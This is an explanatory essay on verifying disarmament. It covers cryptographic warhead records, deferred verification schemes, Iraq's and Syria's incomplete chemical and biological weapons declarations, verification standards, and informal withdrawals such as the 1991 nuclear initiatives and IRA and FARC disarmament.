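The entries also describe the stock only as it was on the day the state wrote them, so the proposal begins with a freeze. North Korea would stop producing weapons material and agree not to move items between sites. Satellites would monitor for traffic, and inspectors would tag the weapons as they reached each site. The United States would prefer to choose the sites at random, while North Korea would probably want to start with sites that are already known. Accurate entries for those sites would be little evidence that the other entries are accurate.

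Once the state has opened every entry, inspectors can add up the declared plutonium and compare the total with an estimate of past production. Glaser and Patton (2018), in *Deferred Verification*, judged that graphite samples from North Korea's Yongbyon reactor could determine its plutonium output to within 3 kg, less than one significant quantity. This comparison would be a powerful check on omissions, but only for plutonium and only at the end of the process.

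The seals must remain secure for as long as that takes. If the state could find two declarations with the same code, it could show whichever suited it. Researchers have already produced two different PDF files with the same code under SHA-1, an older hash function, though cryptographers had expected this weakness for years. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the seal remains secure as long as one of them does, and resealing the declaration if doubts arise.

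### Following each warhead

An escrow records what a state held on one day, but warheads are moved, repaired and eventually dismantled. The 2025 design by Perry and Zhukov extends the idea to a running record by giving each warhead a "passport", a chain of sealed entries. Every time something happens to the warhead, its owner adds an entry with the date, place, operation and people responsible, and sends the seal to the other country. Each entry contains the seal of the one before it, so changing an old entry would break the chain.

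The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a short file showing that the hidden entry obeys the treaty's rules without revealing what the entry contains. The rules might allow warheads to be dismantled only at certain sites, or require a rail journey to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, the owner can't produce the normal proof. It has to mark the entry as an exception and explain the delay, and the other country can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission.

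At agreed intervals, each country can pick some of the other's seals and ask to see particular details. Russia might learn that one entry records maintenance at Pantex, the American assembly plant in Texas. If it also asks for the link to the previous entry, it learns that both entries concern the same warhead. Until a country sees these links, it cannot tell from the seals even how many warheads there are.

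In tests, the software took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof and about 0.02 seconds to check it. Storage isn't a problem either, since 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up about 22 gigabytes. The design combines an American hash function standard with a Russian one, so each country can use a hash function it trusts.

The system depends on the database each country already keeps for its own use. Perry and Zhukov argue that running a false version alongside it would be dangerous, because staff could lose track of real weapons and foreign intelligence might notice discrepancies. This is a good argument against falsifying thousands of entries, but a weaker one against leaving out a small group of warheads from the beginning, since a warhead with no passport generates no entries to check.

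Other records might expose hidden warheads. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2024) proposes comparing the warheads' passports with data from the equipment that crews use to transport and handle them. If a special trailer made a journey that matched no passport, inspectors could ask about it. A state could avoid this by moving the hidden warheads in an ordinary van or by leaving them where they are.

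### Letting some of the stock wait

Both cryptographic schemes require a state to record where its weapons are, even if it keeps the record sealed. In UNIDIR's *Deferred Verification* (2017), Podvig and Joseph Rodgers proposed an approach that needs no such record. A state could keep its weapons out of inspectors' reach for years if it declared exactly how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the weapons contain.

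The state divides its nuclear complex into two parts. The closed part holds weapons, their components and other secret material, and inspectors do not check the material there. The open part holds everything else, including all the plants that could make more. Inspectors can search the open part, measure its material and go through the production records. The state may take material out of the closed part but may never add any.

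Before material leaves the closed part, workers melt it down or otherwise change it so that it no longer reveals anything about a weapon's design. Inspectors can then weigh it directly, with no need for information barriers or secret measurements. They subtract each removal from the declared total:

material still in the closed part = amount declared − amount removed

When the answer reaches zero, the state opens the closed part and inspectors confirm that it is empty.

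The proposal works because governments know what is in their weapons far better than what is in their waste tanks. Podvig and Rodgers expect a state to know the amount in each weapon "probably down to a gram". Publishing the total need not reveal how much is in any one weapon. The United States, for example, has released a combined figure of 67.7 tonnes for the plutonium in its active weapons and in the weapons and components stored at Pantex.

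Inspectors would still have to establish that nothing undeclared was in the part open to them. The IAEA did something similar in Canada, which had separated about 17 kg of plutonium by 1954 and later produced about 250 kg in used fuel for the United States. Canada handed over more than 300,000 pages of records, but the IAEA did not conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2005, five years after Canada accepted the Additional Protocol. Verifying a country with a large weapons programme in this way could take decades.

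A state can also hide material in the closed part of its stock. Suppose it declares 50 tonnes of plutonium there but has 51. Over thirty years, inspectors measure 50 tonnes coming out, and every removal matches the books. The state still has a tonne, or 125 significant quantities, when its rivals have given up most of theirs. To hide that tonne, it would also have to understate its past production by the same amount, but for a large arsenal that could fall within the margin of error.

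Glaser and Patton call this the "closed-segment hedge" and warn that fear of it could derail disarmament long before anyone had cheated. They suggest watching storage areas from outside, perhaps with cameras on tethered balloons, and blocking bunker doors with 40-tonne concrete blocks while the closed part is large. When only a few sites and roughly a tonne of material remain, inspectors could control everything that crosses the perimeter, as Americans did at the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty. The state would then find it hard to remove the extra material secretly before the final inspection, unless it had already done so before the perimeter was controlled.

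## What did Iraq and Syria show about incomplete declarations?

Iraq and Syria each told inspectors that their banned weapons were gone. The inspectors rightly refused to accept either declaration as complete, since both governments had left things out. But Iraq had destroyed nearly all the weapons it couldn't account for, while Syria had kept some of its own, so gaps in a country's accounts didn't prove that it had a hidden stock.

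### Iraq destroys its weapons in secret

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA supervised the nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), supervised the rest.

Iraq admitted having chemical weapons and missiles but denied having a biological or nuclear weapons programme. It also left some weapons out of its declaration. In early July 1991 Hussein Kamal, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, ordered staff to destroy them without telling the inspectors. Iraq later explained that the weapons would have complicated and prolonged the inspections, according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM.

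Iraqi officials admitted to part of this destruction in March 1992. They kept hiding the destruction of the biological weapons, according to a later report by the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. Iraq also said that it had destroyed most of its records.

South Africa had also dismantled its weapons before inspectors arrived, but it could still show them the uranium and thousands of pages of operating records. Iraq could offer mostly scrap metal, contaminated soil and statements from officials who had already lied.

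### Counting from fragments, papers and people

UNSCOM tried to reconcile the totals for each type of weapon, as other inspectors do for nuclear material. The number of weapons that Iraq had neither used nor destroyed in front of inspectors should have matched the number accounted for by the debris from the secret destruction.

This worked best for the Scud, an imported missile. Iraq declared 819 Scuds, and UNSCOM was satisfied that it had accounted for 817. UNMOVIC was less sure because Iraq claimed to have fired 14 of them as targets in a project to intercept missiles, and UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq would have used such valuable weapons that way.

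Inspectors had more trouble with the warheads. They tried to account for those that Iraq had built to carry chemical or biological agents by counting the metal rings used in the structure, and came up at least 16 to 30 short. But some of the rings also fitted missile bodies, and while inspectors were out of the country from the end of 1998 until November 2002, Iraq used about half of a stock of several thousand rings in a new missile. UNMOVIC concluded that an accurate count was no longer possible.

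Digging up bombs had similar limits. Iraq said it had blown up its biological R-400 bombs at a firing range. In 1997 inspectors dug up three intact bombs and pieces of about 20 others there, but stopped because unexploded munitions made the work dangerous. Iraq resumed the digging in February 2003 and had recovered eight complete bombs and 94 base plates by 3 March. But the biological and chemical versions had base plates that couldn't be told apart, so UNMOVIC thought even this excavation was unlikely to settle the count.

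Documents were better at exposing false statements. Iraq said it had used certain rocket-engine turbo-pumps in tests before the war, but UNSCOM obtained papers proving that two of them had reached Iraq six months after the supposed tests. Inspectors could also check some accounts of timing against high-altitude photographs, since a warhead has to leave its hiding place before it can arrive at the destruction site.

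By early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of a biological weapons programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents on a large scale but still denied putting them into weapons. After Kamal defected to Jordan the following month, Iraq blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm and revised its declarations again.

A new document could also increase the amount unaccounted for. UNMOVIC received an Iraqi air force paper indicating that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than inspectors had believed. That is about a fifth of all the aerial bombs Iraq had made or bought for chemical or biological use, and it put the fate of about 1,000 tonnes of agent in doubt. Iraq replied that the officer who compiled the paper had left out three airbases whose records were lost in 1991. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation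 in March 2003.

Inspectors turned to interviews to fill the gaps, but they first needed the names of people to interview. Iraq listed fewer than 132 specialists for its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's own database had more than 325 people from a single establishment.

### What stayed unaccounted for

By March 2003 UNMOVIC had identified about 100 unresolved issues. These were among the largest:

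| Item | Iraq's account | What inspectors could not account for |
|---|---|---|
| Scud missiles | 819 imported | 2, plus doubts about 14 that Iraq said it had fired as targets |
| Scud-type warheads | 819 imported and 121 made in Iraq | About 50 |
| R-400 bombs | 1,550 made | At least 300–350 |
| Artillery shells filled with mustard agent | 13,500 left before the Gulf War | 550 |
| Aerial bombs filled with mustard agent | Some lost in an accidental fire | Up to 450, holding about 70 tonnes |
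| VX, a nerve agent | 3.9 tonnes made, all destroyed | How much Iraq had really made and destroyed |
| Anthrax | 8,445 litres made, any left over destroyed | About 10,000 litres |

Some of these gaps were small compared with the programme. Iraq had filled about 70,000 artillery shells with chemical agents, so the missing 550 were less than 1 per cent of the total. An army that fires tens of thousands of shells in a long war could easily miscount by that much. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission blamed the discrepancy on approximate figures.

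The threat from missing weapons also depended on whether their contents would still work. UNMOVIC tested mustard agent from shells that had been in storage for over 12 years and found it was still highly pure. Nerve agents in Iraqi rockets had begun to degrade within months, and UNMOVIC expected any botulinum toxin left from 1991 to be inactive. A missing mustard shell could therefore still be usable, but a missing nerve agent rocket probably wasn't unless someone refilled it.

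VX was harder to judge. Until 1995 Iraq admitted to making only laboratory quantities. It later declared 3.9 tonnes, and experts whom UNSCOM convened in 1998 thought it could have made as much as 50 to 100 tonnes of uncertain quality. In February 2003 Iraq offered to measure the VX in the soil where it had dumped 1.5 tonnes. UNMOVIC answered that it needed to know whether Iraq had learned to make VX that would stay stable in storage, not how much was in the soil.

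### How 3,400 litres of anthrax became 10,000

Inspectors had to estimate the amount of anthrax from indirect evidence because they could not dig it up and count it. Iraq said that about 3,400 litres remained after it filled its weapons, and that staff destroyed this at Al Hakam, the main production plant, in July and August 1991.

UNMOVIC had information it considered credible that Iraq's total stock of biological agents had been 7,000 litres larger than declared, and thought the extra was most likely all anthrax. It then checked whether Iraq could have produced that much. The fermenters at Al Hakam and at a vaccine plant could have made about 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of 1991. Inspectors had found traces of anthrax on equipment at the vaccine plant, and a senior scientist there contradicted Iraq's declaration by saying the fermenters had been running at that time. Making 7,000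 litres would have taken about 140 kg of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kg as lost or stolen.

Adding the two amounts gives:

3,400 + 7,000 = 10,400 litres

UNMOVIC also doubted Iraq's account of destroying its anthrax. It believed that Iraq had moved the anthrax away from Al Hakam before the war. By June 1991 staff were cleaning the plant to hide its purpose, and inspectors might have arrived at any time, so bringing the anthrax back to destroy it would have been very risky. UNMOVIC therefore stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

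Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them. A plant that could have made 7,000 litres did not necessarily do so. Even if Iraq never took the anthrax back to Al Hakam, it could have destroyed it somewhere else. UNMOVIC acknowledged that Iraq might have destroyed it later and asked for proof, which Iraq might not have had.

### What the Survey Group found

Governments and inspectors drew different conclusions from these gaps. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in February 2003 that many governments' intelligence agencies were convinced Iraq still had banned weapons. He said inspectors could report only on evidence they could examine and present publicly. According to the transcript published by the National Security Archive, he asked Iraq to hand over any banned weapons it had or provide credible evidence that it had none.

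The United States and its allies invaded the following month. The Iraq Survey Group, which then had access that earlier inspectors had lacked, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical stockpile by the end of 1991, most of it in July. Charles Duelfer, the CIA's special adviser to the group, told the US Senate that Iraq had also destroyed its biological stocks after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

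The Iraq Survey Group recovered a small number of pre-1991 chemical munitions that had escaped destruction or been only partly damaged, and it said more might be found. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer could not rule out a slim possibility that other remnants were hidden. The group also judged that Saddam had always meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended and conditions were favourable.

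The problem with the missing items was mostly a lack of evidence. Iraq had destroyed some engine parts so thoroughly that UNSCOM could not count what was left, and the more completely it destroyed a weapon, the less evidence it had of the destruction. In 1999 the Security Council had required that demands on Iraq be clear and precise, so UNMOVIC listed specific steps that Iraq could take on each issue. Many of these steps involved providing documents that Iraq said it no longer had.

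Iraq denied both its nuclear and biological weapons programmes in 1991, but inspectors reached a firmer conclusion about the nuclear one. The IAEA (2003) reported that no nuclear disarmament issues remained unresolved by December 1998. One likely reason for the difference is that a nuclear weapons programme needs fissile material, which is scarce and measurable, whereas a biological programme can restart from a seed culture. UNMOVIC thought Iraq still had the skills, equipment and materials to make anthrax on its previous scale.

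### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avert air strikes threatened after a chemical attack outside Damascus. AP (2026) reported that it declared chemical weapons activity at 26 locations. All the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 were later destroyed abroad, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

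These checks covered only what was on the list. In the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the director-general said inspectors had found so many gaps, discrepancies and inconsistencies over 12 years that they still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. They had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not verified.

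Meanwhile, investigators kept finding that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended some of its rights.

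The OPCW thus avoided accepting a false declaration. But until President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in December 2024, it could not say where the missing weapons were, and no member had requested a challenge inspection to look for them.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Syria's new government invited inspectors in, and they began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. It decided to start again with a full reassessment and a new inventory of sites, equipment and munitions, according to a March 2026 OPCW report.

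In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products, and further samples taken in January 2026 contained a second agent. The authorities also handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January and more than 7,500 pages in March.

Authorities reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but the cylinders then disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March 2026 the inspectors left the country because of threats to their safety. They returned after conditions improved and sent a team to several undeclared sites in early May.

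This time they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria added 42 bombs to its declaration and destroyed them, and the OPCW verified this in August. It was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to Ibrahim's report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

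Russia objected when the Security Council discussed the finds on 4 June. Its delegate thought the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly, called for an examination free of politics, and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself".

The new government has an obvious interest in blaming Assad, and finding a bomb in a bunker doesn't establish who put it there. The Islamic State group also used chemical weapons during the war. However, aerial bombs point to a force with aircraft, and the documents found with the munitions may help to establish who owned them. Russia's reported complaint was about blame and the OPCW's credibility, and gives no reason to doubt that the munitions existed.

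By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 suspected locations in Syria and judged that it might have to declare at least four of them. At the same rate, it might have to declare somewhat fewer than 20 out of 100 locations. This estimate is rough because inspectors chose sites based on their importance and how safely they could be reached, and some laboratory results were still pending. France told the Security Council that the finds had only begun to reveal the extent of the hidden programme.

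Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, said on 24 November that earlier that month a team had identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons. The day before her statement, a Syrian minister had announced that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Ibrahim's account of Dallafior's speech mentions the 42 bombs but no missile, so it's unclear how the two announcements are related.

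By October the authorities had provided more than 100,000 documents and discussed a road map with the OPCW for closing the case, according to ABC Color's *Siria y la OPAQ trabajan en una hoja de ruta* (2026). A lack of money may delay the closure. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reported that members of the convention, particularly the United States, have been late in paying their dues, and that Dallafior has warned that the OPCW may have to cut back its visits to Syria.

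### Which signs pointed the right way?

Before the outcomes were known, the two cases looked alike in several respects:

| Sign | Iraq, March 2003 | Syria, before Assad's fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the accounts | About 100 unresolved issues | Most of the 26 issues unresolved |
| Unreliable declarations | Repeated revisions, several of them forced | Gaps and inconsistencies since 2014 |
| Obstruction | Blocked access in 1991, false denials until 1995 | No compliance with the 2020 demands |
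| Use after the declared destruction | None known | Repeated |
| **What later searches found** | **Almost everything destroyed in 1991** | **Dozens of hidden munitions so far** |

In both countries, gaps, revisions and obstruction would have suggested a hidden stock, but that conclusion was wrong for Iraq. Much of what Iraq hid was the history of its programmes and how it had ended them. Revisions can even be a sign of honesty. Syria amended its declaration in 2026 because a new government was helping inspectors correct it. The cylinders near Aleppo vanished under that cooperating government, but if they had vanished under Assad, it would have looked like clear evidence of concealment.

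Laboratory samples have a similar weakness, because they show what was once in a place or container. The anthrax traces at the Iraqi vaccine plant were good evidence of undeclared production, but they could not show that any anthrax was left in 2003. Results can also conflict. In 1998 an analysis of Iraqi warhead fragments found traces of VX breakdown products. In a second round, two laboratories found no nerve agent traces. A third found a chemical that could have come from a nerve agent or, according to some experts, from detergent. The samples from Syria's buried barrels were stronger evidence of a remaining stock because inspectors took them from the barrels' contents.

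Bayes' rule helps to show why some signs deserve more weight than others. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking a hidden stock is as likely as not. Suppose also that 90 per cent of states with a hidden stock have serious gaps in their accounts, but so do 80 per cent of states that destroyed their weapons in secret. Finding such gaps raises the probability of a hidden stock only slightly:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53 per cent

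Now suppose that 30 per cent of states with a hidden stock use it, and that investigators wrongly report such use in 1 per cent of states without one. A finding of use raises the probability much further:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 97 per cent

If investigators find no use, the probability falls only to 41 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the pattern fits both cases. Syria's continued attacks with sarin, a nerve agent that someone has to manufacture, were strong evidence that its declaration was false. Chlorine attacks were weaker evidence because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical. In Iraq, the lack of any known use after 1991 was mildly reassuring but could not have proved that the declaration was complete.

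An analyst could also go wrong by counting every gap separately. In the example, one gap multiplies the odds of a hidden stock by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If Iraq's 100 unresolved issues had been independent of one another, together they would have multiplied the odds by:

1.125^100 ≈ 130,000

That near certainty would be unreliable, because many of the gaps in Iraq's declarations had the same cause. Officials had destroyed weapons in secret and, by their own account, destroyed the records too. If that caused all the gaps, they would count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the probability would stay near 53 per cent.

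Inspectors could learn more by testing specific claims. Before the invasion, UNMOVIC received many intelligence reports about underground factories, mobile laboratories and convoys carrying banned weapons. It searched the underground sites it could locate, sometimes with ground-penetrating radar, and found nothing of special interest. It also found no banned chemical or biological work from the years when inspectors were away. UNMOVIC was able to detect violations, as it did when it established that a new Iraqi missile could fly up to 183 km, beyond the 150 km limit. Iraq began destroying these missiles on 1 March 2003.

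Each failed lead should have lowered confidence in the intelligence behind it, especially if the lead was precise. Many reports gave no exact location, and Iraq could have moved a mobile laboratory or taken it apart. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors, according to a transcript from CNN (2003).

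In Iraq, the results of these searches were the clearest evidence of the truth, but UNMOVIC had been inspecting for less than four months when the invasion began. In Syria, even with a cooperative government, inspectors took about 14 months from their first visits to suspected sites to find the hidden bombs.

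## When do governments accept a withdrawal they cannot fully check?

Governments had to decide what to do about Iraq and Syria long before inspectors could tell them whether the weapons were gone. Woolf (2011) points out in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, that no treaty can be completely verified. Satellites and inspectors supply evidence, but political leaders decide whether it shows compliance and how much doubt to accept.

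### How much cheating matters

In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to cancel out the advantage. The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax because it tolerated small violations. The Soviet Union might break rules for no military gain, and letting it do so would still hurt the United States politically. The administration asked for "effective" verification, which was also meant to catch these lesser violations.

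Woolf found that officials described the two standards in much the same way when defending a treaty in the Senate. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, told senators that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force of missiles banned by the INF Treaty without giving some sign of it.

Whether a violation is significant depends on what weapons the other side has. Suppose two states agree to equal limits, one hides 20 extra warheads, and each hidden warhead could destroy five of the other side's weapons in a surprise attack. That last assumption favors the attacker, because submarines at sea are very hard to hit.

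| Agreed limit for each side | Cheat's total | Victim's weapons after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,520 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | It had none to begin with |

If each side is limited to 1,500 warheads, 20 hidden ones add 1.3 per cent to the cheat's arsenal, and the other side could still retaliate with 1,400. If the limit is zero, the same 20 make the cheat the only nuclear power of the two. Inspectors who could reliably find 200 hidden warheads but not 20 might therefore be good enough to verify the limit of 1,500 but useless for verifying a limit of zero.

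The standard also involves time. Detection comes soon enough if:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation does harm

A state with 1,500 warheads can respond to cheating with weapons it has already deployed, while a disarmed state would have to build them first. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Fetter (1996) estimated that a former nuclear power might need as little as a month to design and make a bomb if it had the plutonium or enriched uranium in store, and six to twelve months to build and run a plant to extract plutonium from reactor fuel. Warheads that already exist are ready at once, so inspectors can't give timely warning of them.

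### The risk that remains

Fetter thought a state could hide a few dozen warheads, perhaps even a few hundred, however intrusive the inspections. Years of finding nothing might reassure people, but he warned against too much confidence, because waiting does little to expose a well-hidden store.

He argues that governments should compare the risk of undetected cheating with the benefits of the agreement, rather than require perfect verification. The risk depends less on the inspections than on whether a disarmed state might turn hostile, what it could achieve with a handful of weapons, and how well others have prepared. Few people in Washington worry about bombs that Britain or France might be hiding. Other governments found South Africa's disarmament easier to believe because it had little reason to keep its weapons.

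Governments can prepare by building defences, promising to defend one another, or keeping the means to rearm. But a state that is allowed to keep bomb parts and weapons laboratories can cheat more easily, and in a crisis several states might race to reassemble their arsenals.

Fetter argued that verification is useful even if states must trust each other before they can rely on it, because trust and verification develop together. Relations between Washington and Moscow had to improve before the START negotiations could make real progress, but the two sides would not have signed or ratified the treaty without its inspections. He concluded that nuclear disarmament will become possible when small-scale cheating "no longer seems very likely or very important".

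### What the sceptics say

Sceptics answer that states do cheat, and that the victims often let them. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, would replace Reagan's maxim "trust but verify" with "verify but still don't trust". They studied four violators: Germany after the First World War, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. Neither inspections nor the threat of punishment prevented the violations, and only the Soviet case ended peacefully.

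The Soviet case is the most awkward for anyone who relies on detection, because it shows that even certain detection does not deter a violation if the penalty is close to zero. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted where each side could put its large early-warning radars, and the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. Nobody could hide a building that size from satellites. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviet government expected to be found out and assumed that the American response would be bearable. The United States got its way only after more than six years of pressure and a change of leadership in Moscow.

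The National Institute for Public Policy still holds this view. Its August paper (2026) argued that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements its opponents have abandoned. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written during the Cold War, claimed that many Soviet violations were also militarily significant, and gave the SS-25 long-range missile as an example.

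Koch and colleagues admit that their sample is skewed. They picked only cases in which somebody cheated, so the sample can't show how often states cheat. However, they say that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. An analysis in War on the Rocks covered a broader range of agreements and found that rivals can reach them even when relations are tense, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

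I think the sceptics are right about enforcement, but this doesn't refute Fetter, who also included the response to a violation in the calculation. A government that accepts an imperfect check should therefore decide in advance what it would do about a violation, as Koch and colleagues recommend.

### When access reveals targets

A government that wants more certainty can ask for more access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that the other side may refuse, even if it is honest and wants the agreement, because an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

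Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The first state gets a reward for complying and loses it if caught. Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, the state complies if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice the attempt if it has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer, G is what the state gains by arming successfully, and k is what the attempt costs. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose. It includes λ because success also reveals the attempt.

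Suppose λ = 0.2, S = 10 and k = 1, in any units. If the agreement bans nuclear weapons entirely, a secret arsenal is worth a lot, say G = 40:

2 + 8τ ≥ 8 − 1, so τ must be at least 0.625

If the agreement allows 100 weapons, a few more are worth less, say G = 20:

2 + 8τ ≥ 4 − 1, so τ must be at least 0.125

Suppose also that any inspections good enough to push τ above 0.5 would reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. The limit of 100 still works, because any τ between 0.125 and 0.5 satisfies both sides. The total ban fails, although both sides would be better off with it. The numbers are invented, but Coe and Vaynman draw the same conclusion about limits of zero and 100.

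Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods of history. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself. Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s to Saddam's fear that the United States would use inspections to help overthrow him. Iran's objection to inspectors under the threat of air strikes also fits the pattern.

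How serious the problem is depends on what inspectors need to check. Enrichment plants and reactors are large, few and often civilian, so inspectors can visit them without seeing much else. Turning fissile material into bombs takes little space and might happen on any military base. A ban on producing the material is therefore easier to accept than a ban on making it into weapons.

### Thousands of warheads withdrawn without inspections

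In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union avoided arguing over access by not requesting it. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from ground forces around the world, and he challenged the Soviet Union to do something similar. A coup had failed in Moscow a month earlier, and Americans worried about who would control the Soviet weapons if the country broke up.

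According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018), the Soviet government learned of the plan only hours before the speech. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with his own measures eight days later. Bush added more on 28 January 1992, and President Yeltsin announced Russia's measures the next day. Neither side was legally bound to keep these promises. Most of the American steps did not depend on a Soviet response. Koch notes that only the proposals for talks and for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty, required one.

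NTI estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals so far and more than all the warheads that existed at the start of 2026. Susan Koch, who also helped write the sceptical study of four violators, reports that the total American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994.

The United States and the Soviet Union had spent years haggling over inspections, but they could accept these withdrawals without full checks because both kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a few hundred hidden short-range ones would have changed little. Both also had reasons of their own to get rid of the weapons, and a state has little temptation to cheat when it already wants to do what it promised. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, describe the Soviet reaction as immediate and positive, and say Moscow's reasons closely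 matched Washington's.

In 2002 the Bush administration used this reasoning to defend the Moscow Treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each and had no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told senators that neither side had an interest in evading a treaty that merely recorded cuts both intended to make. Woolf adds that the two sides had not agreed which warheads counted, and that the limit applied only on the last day of 2012, so neither side could violate it before then.

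Informal promises are quick to make, but they leave no record to settle later arguments. Fetter, in *Stockpile declarations*, notes that the 1991 and 1992 initiatives came with no transparency measures. American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its promised cuts to ground-force weapons, and Russia rejected the charge. Without a baseline declaration, outsiders can't tell who is right. Some weapons were also withdrawn but not destroyed. The United States kept some warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage and decided to retire them only in 2010.

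Political upheaval may have made the initiatives possible. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can open the way to arms control, according to a New Books Network summary. The autumn of 1991 looks like a good example, though the same upheaval could have produced a Soviet government that kept all its weapons.

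### Armed groups: the IRA and the FARC

Armed groups rarely have production records or a list of storage sites that outsiders can audit. They buy, steal and smuggle weapons, and individual fighters may hide some for themselves. Whoever certifies the disarmament has to compare the weapons collected with intelligence estimates or with the number of fighters.

The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, gave up its arms in secret. An independent commission led by John de Chastelain, a retired Canadian general, watched the process, as did a Catholic and a Protestant clergyman. On 26 September 2005 the commission announced that the IRA had put all its arms beyond use. It had compared its own inventory with estimates from the British and Irish security services and found them consistent. But it published neither the inventory nor any photographs, and unionist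 politicians, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, complained that they had to take its word.

Within months, in early 2006, a separate body that monitored the ceasefires said it had received reports of weapons held back. De Chastelain's commission looked into similar claims and stood by its conclusion after the Irish police told it they had no intelligence to support them. In 2015, after a killing in Belfast that police linked to IRA members, the official British assessment was that the organisation still had access to some weapons but that its leaders remained committed to peace.

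If the 2015 assessment is correct, the commission was probably wrong that the IRA had given up all its weapons. The disarmament still succeeded by the standard of militarily significant violations, because the IRA did not return to war and a few guns would not have been enough for it to resume its old campaign.

The FARC, Colombia's largest guerrilla group, disarmed more openly. After the 2016 peace agreement, its fighters gathered in camps where a United Nations mission registered their weapons and locked them in containers. The mission also emptied hundreds of caches at locations the FARC supplied. Its final count, in September 2017, was 8,994 weapons, about 1.8 million rounds of ammunition and 38 tonnes of explosives.

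About 7,000 fighters had come to the camps, so the mission collected roughly 1.3 weapons per fighter. That is reassuring, since a group holding back its best arms might have handed over fewer guns than it had fighters. But the ratio leaves out the FARC's part-time militias and doesn't account for how many weapons each fighter had to begin with.

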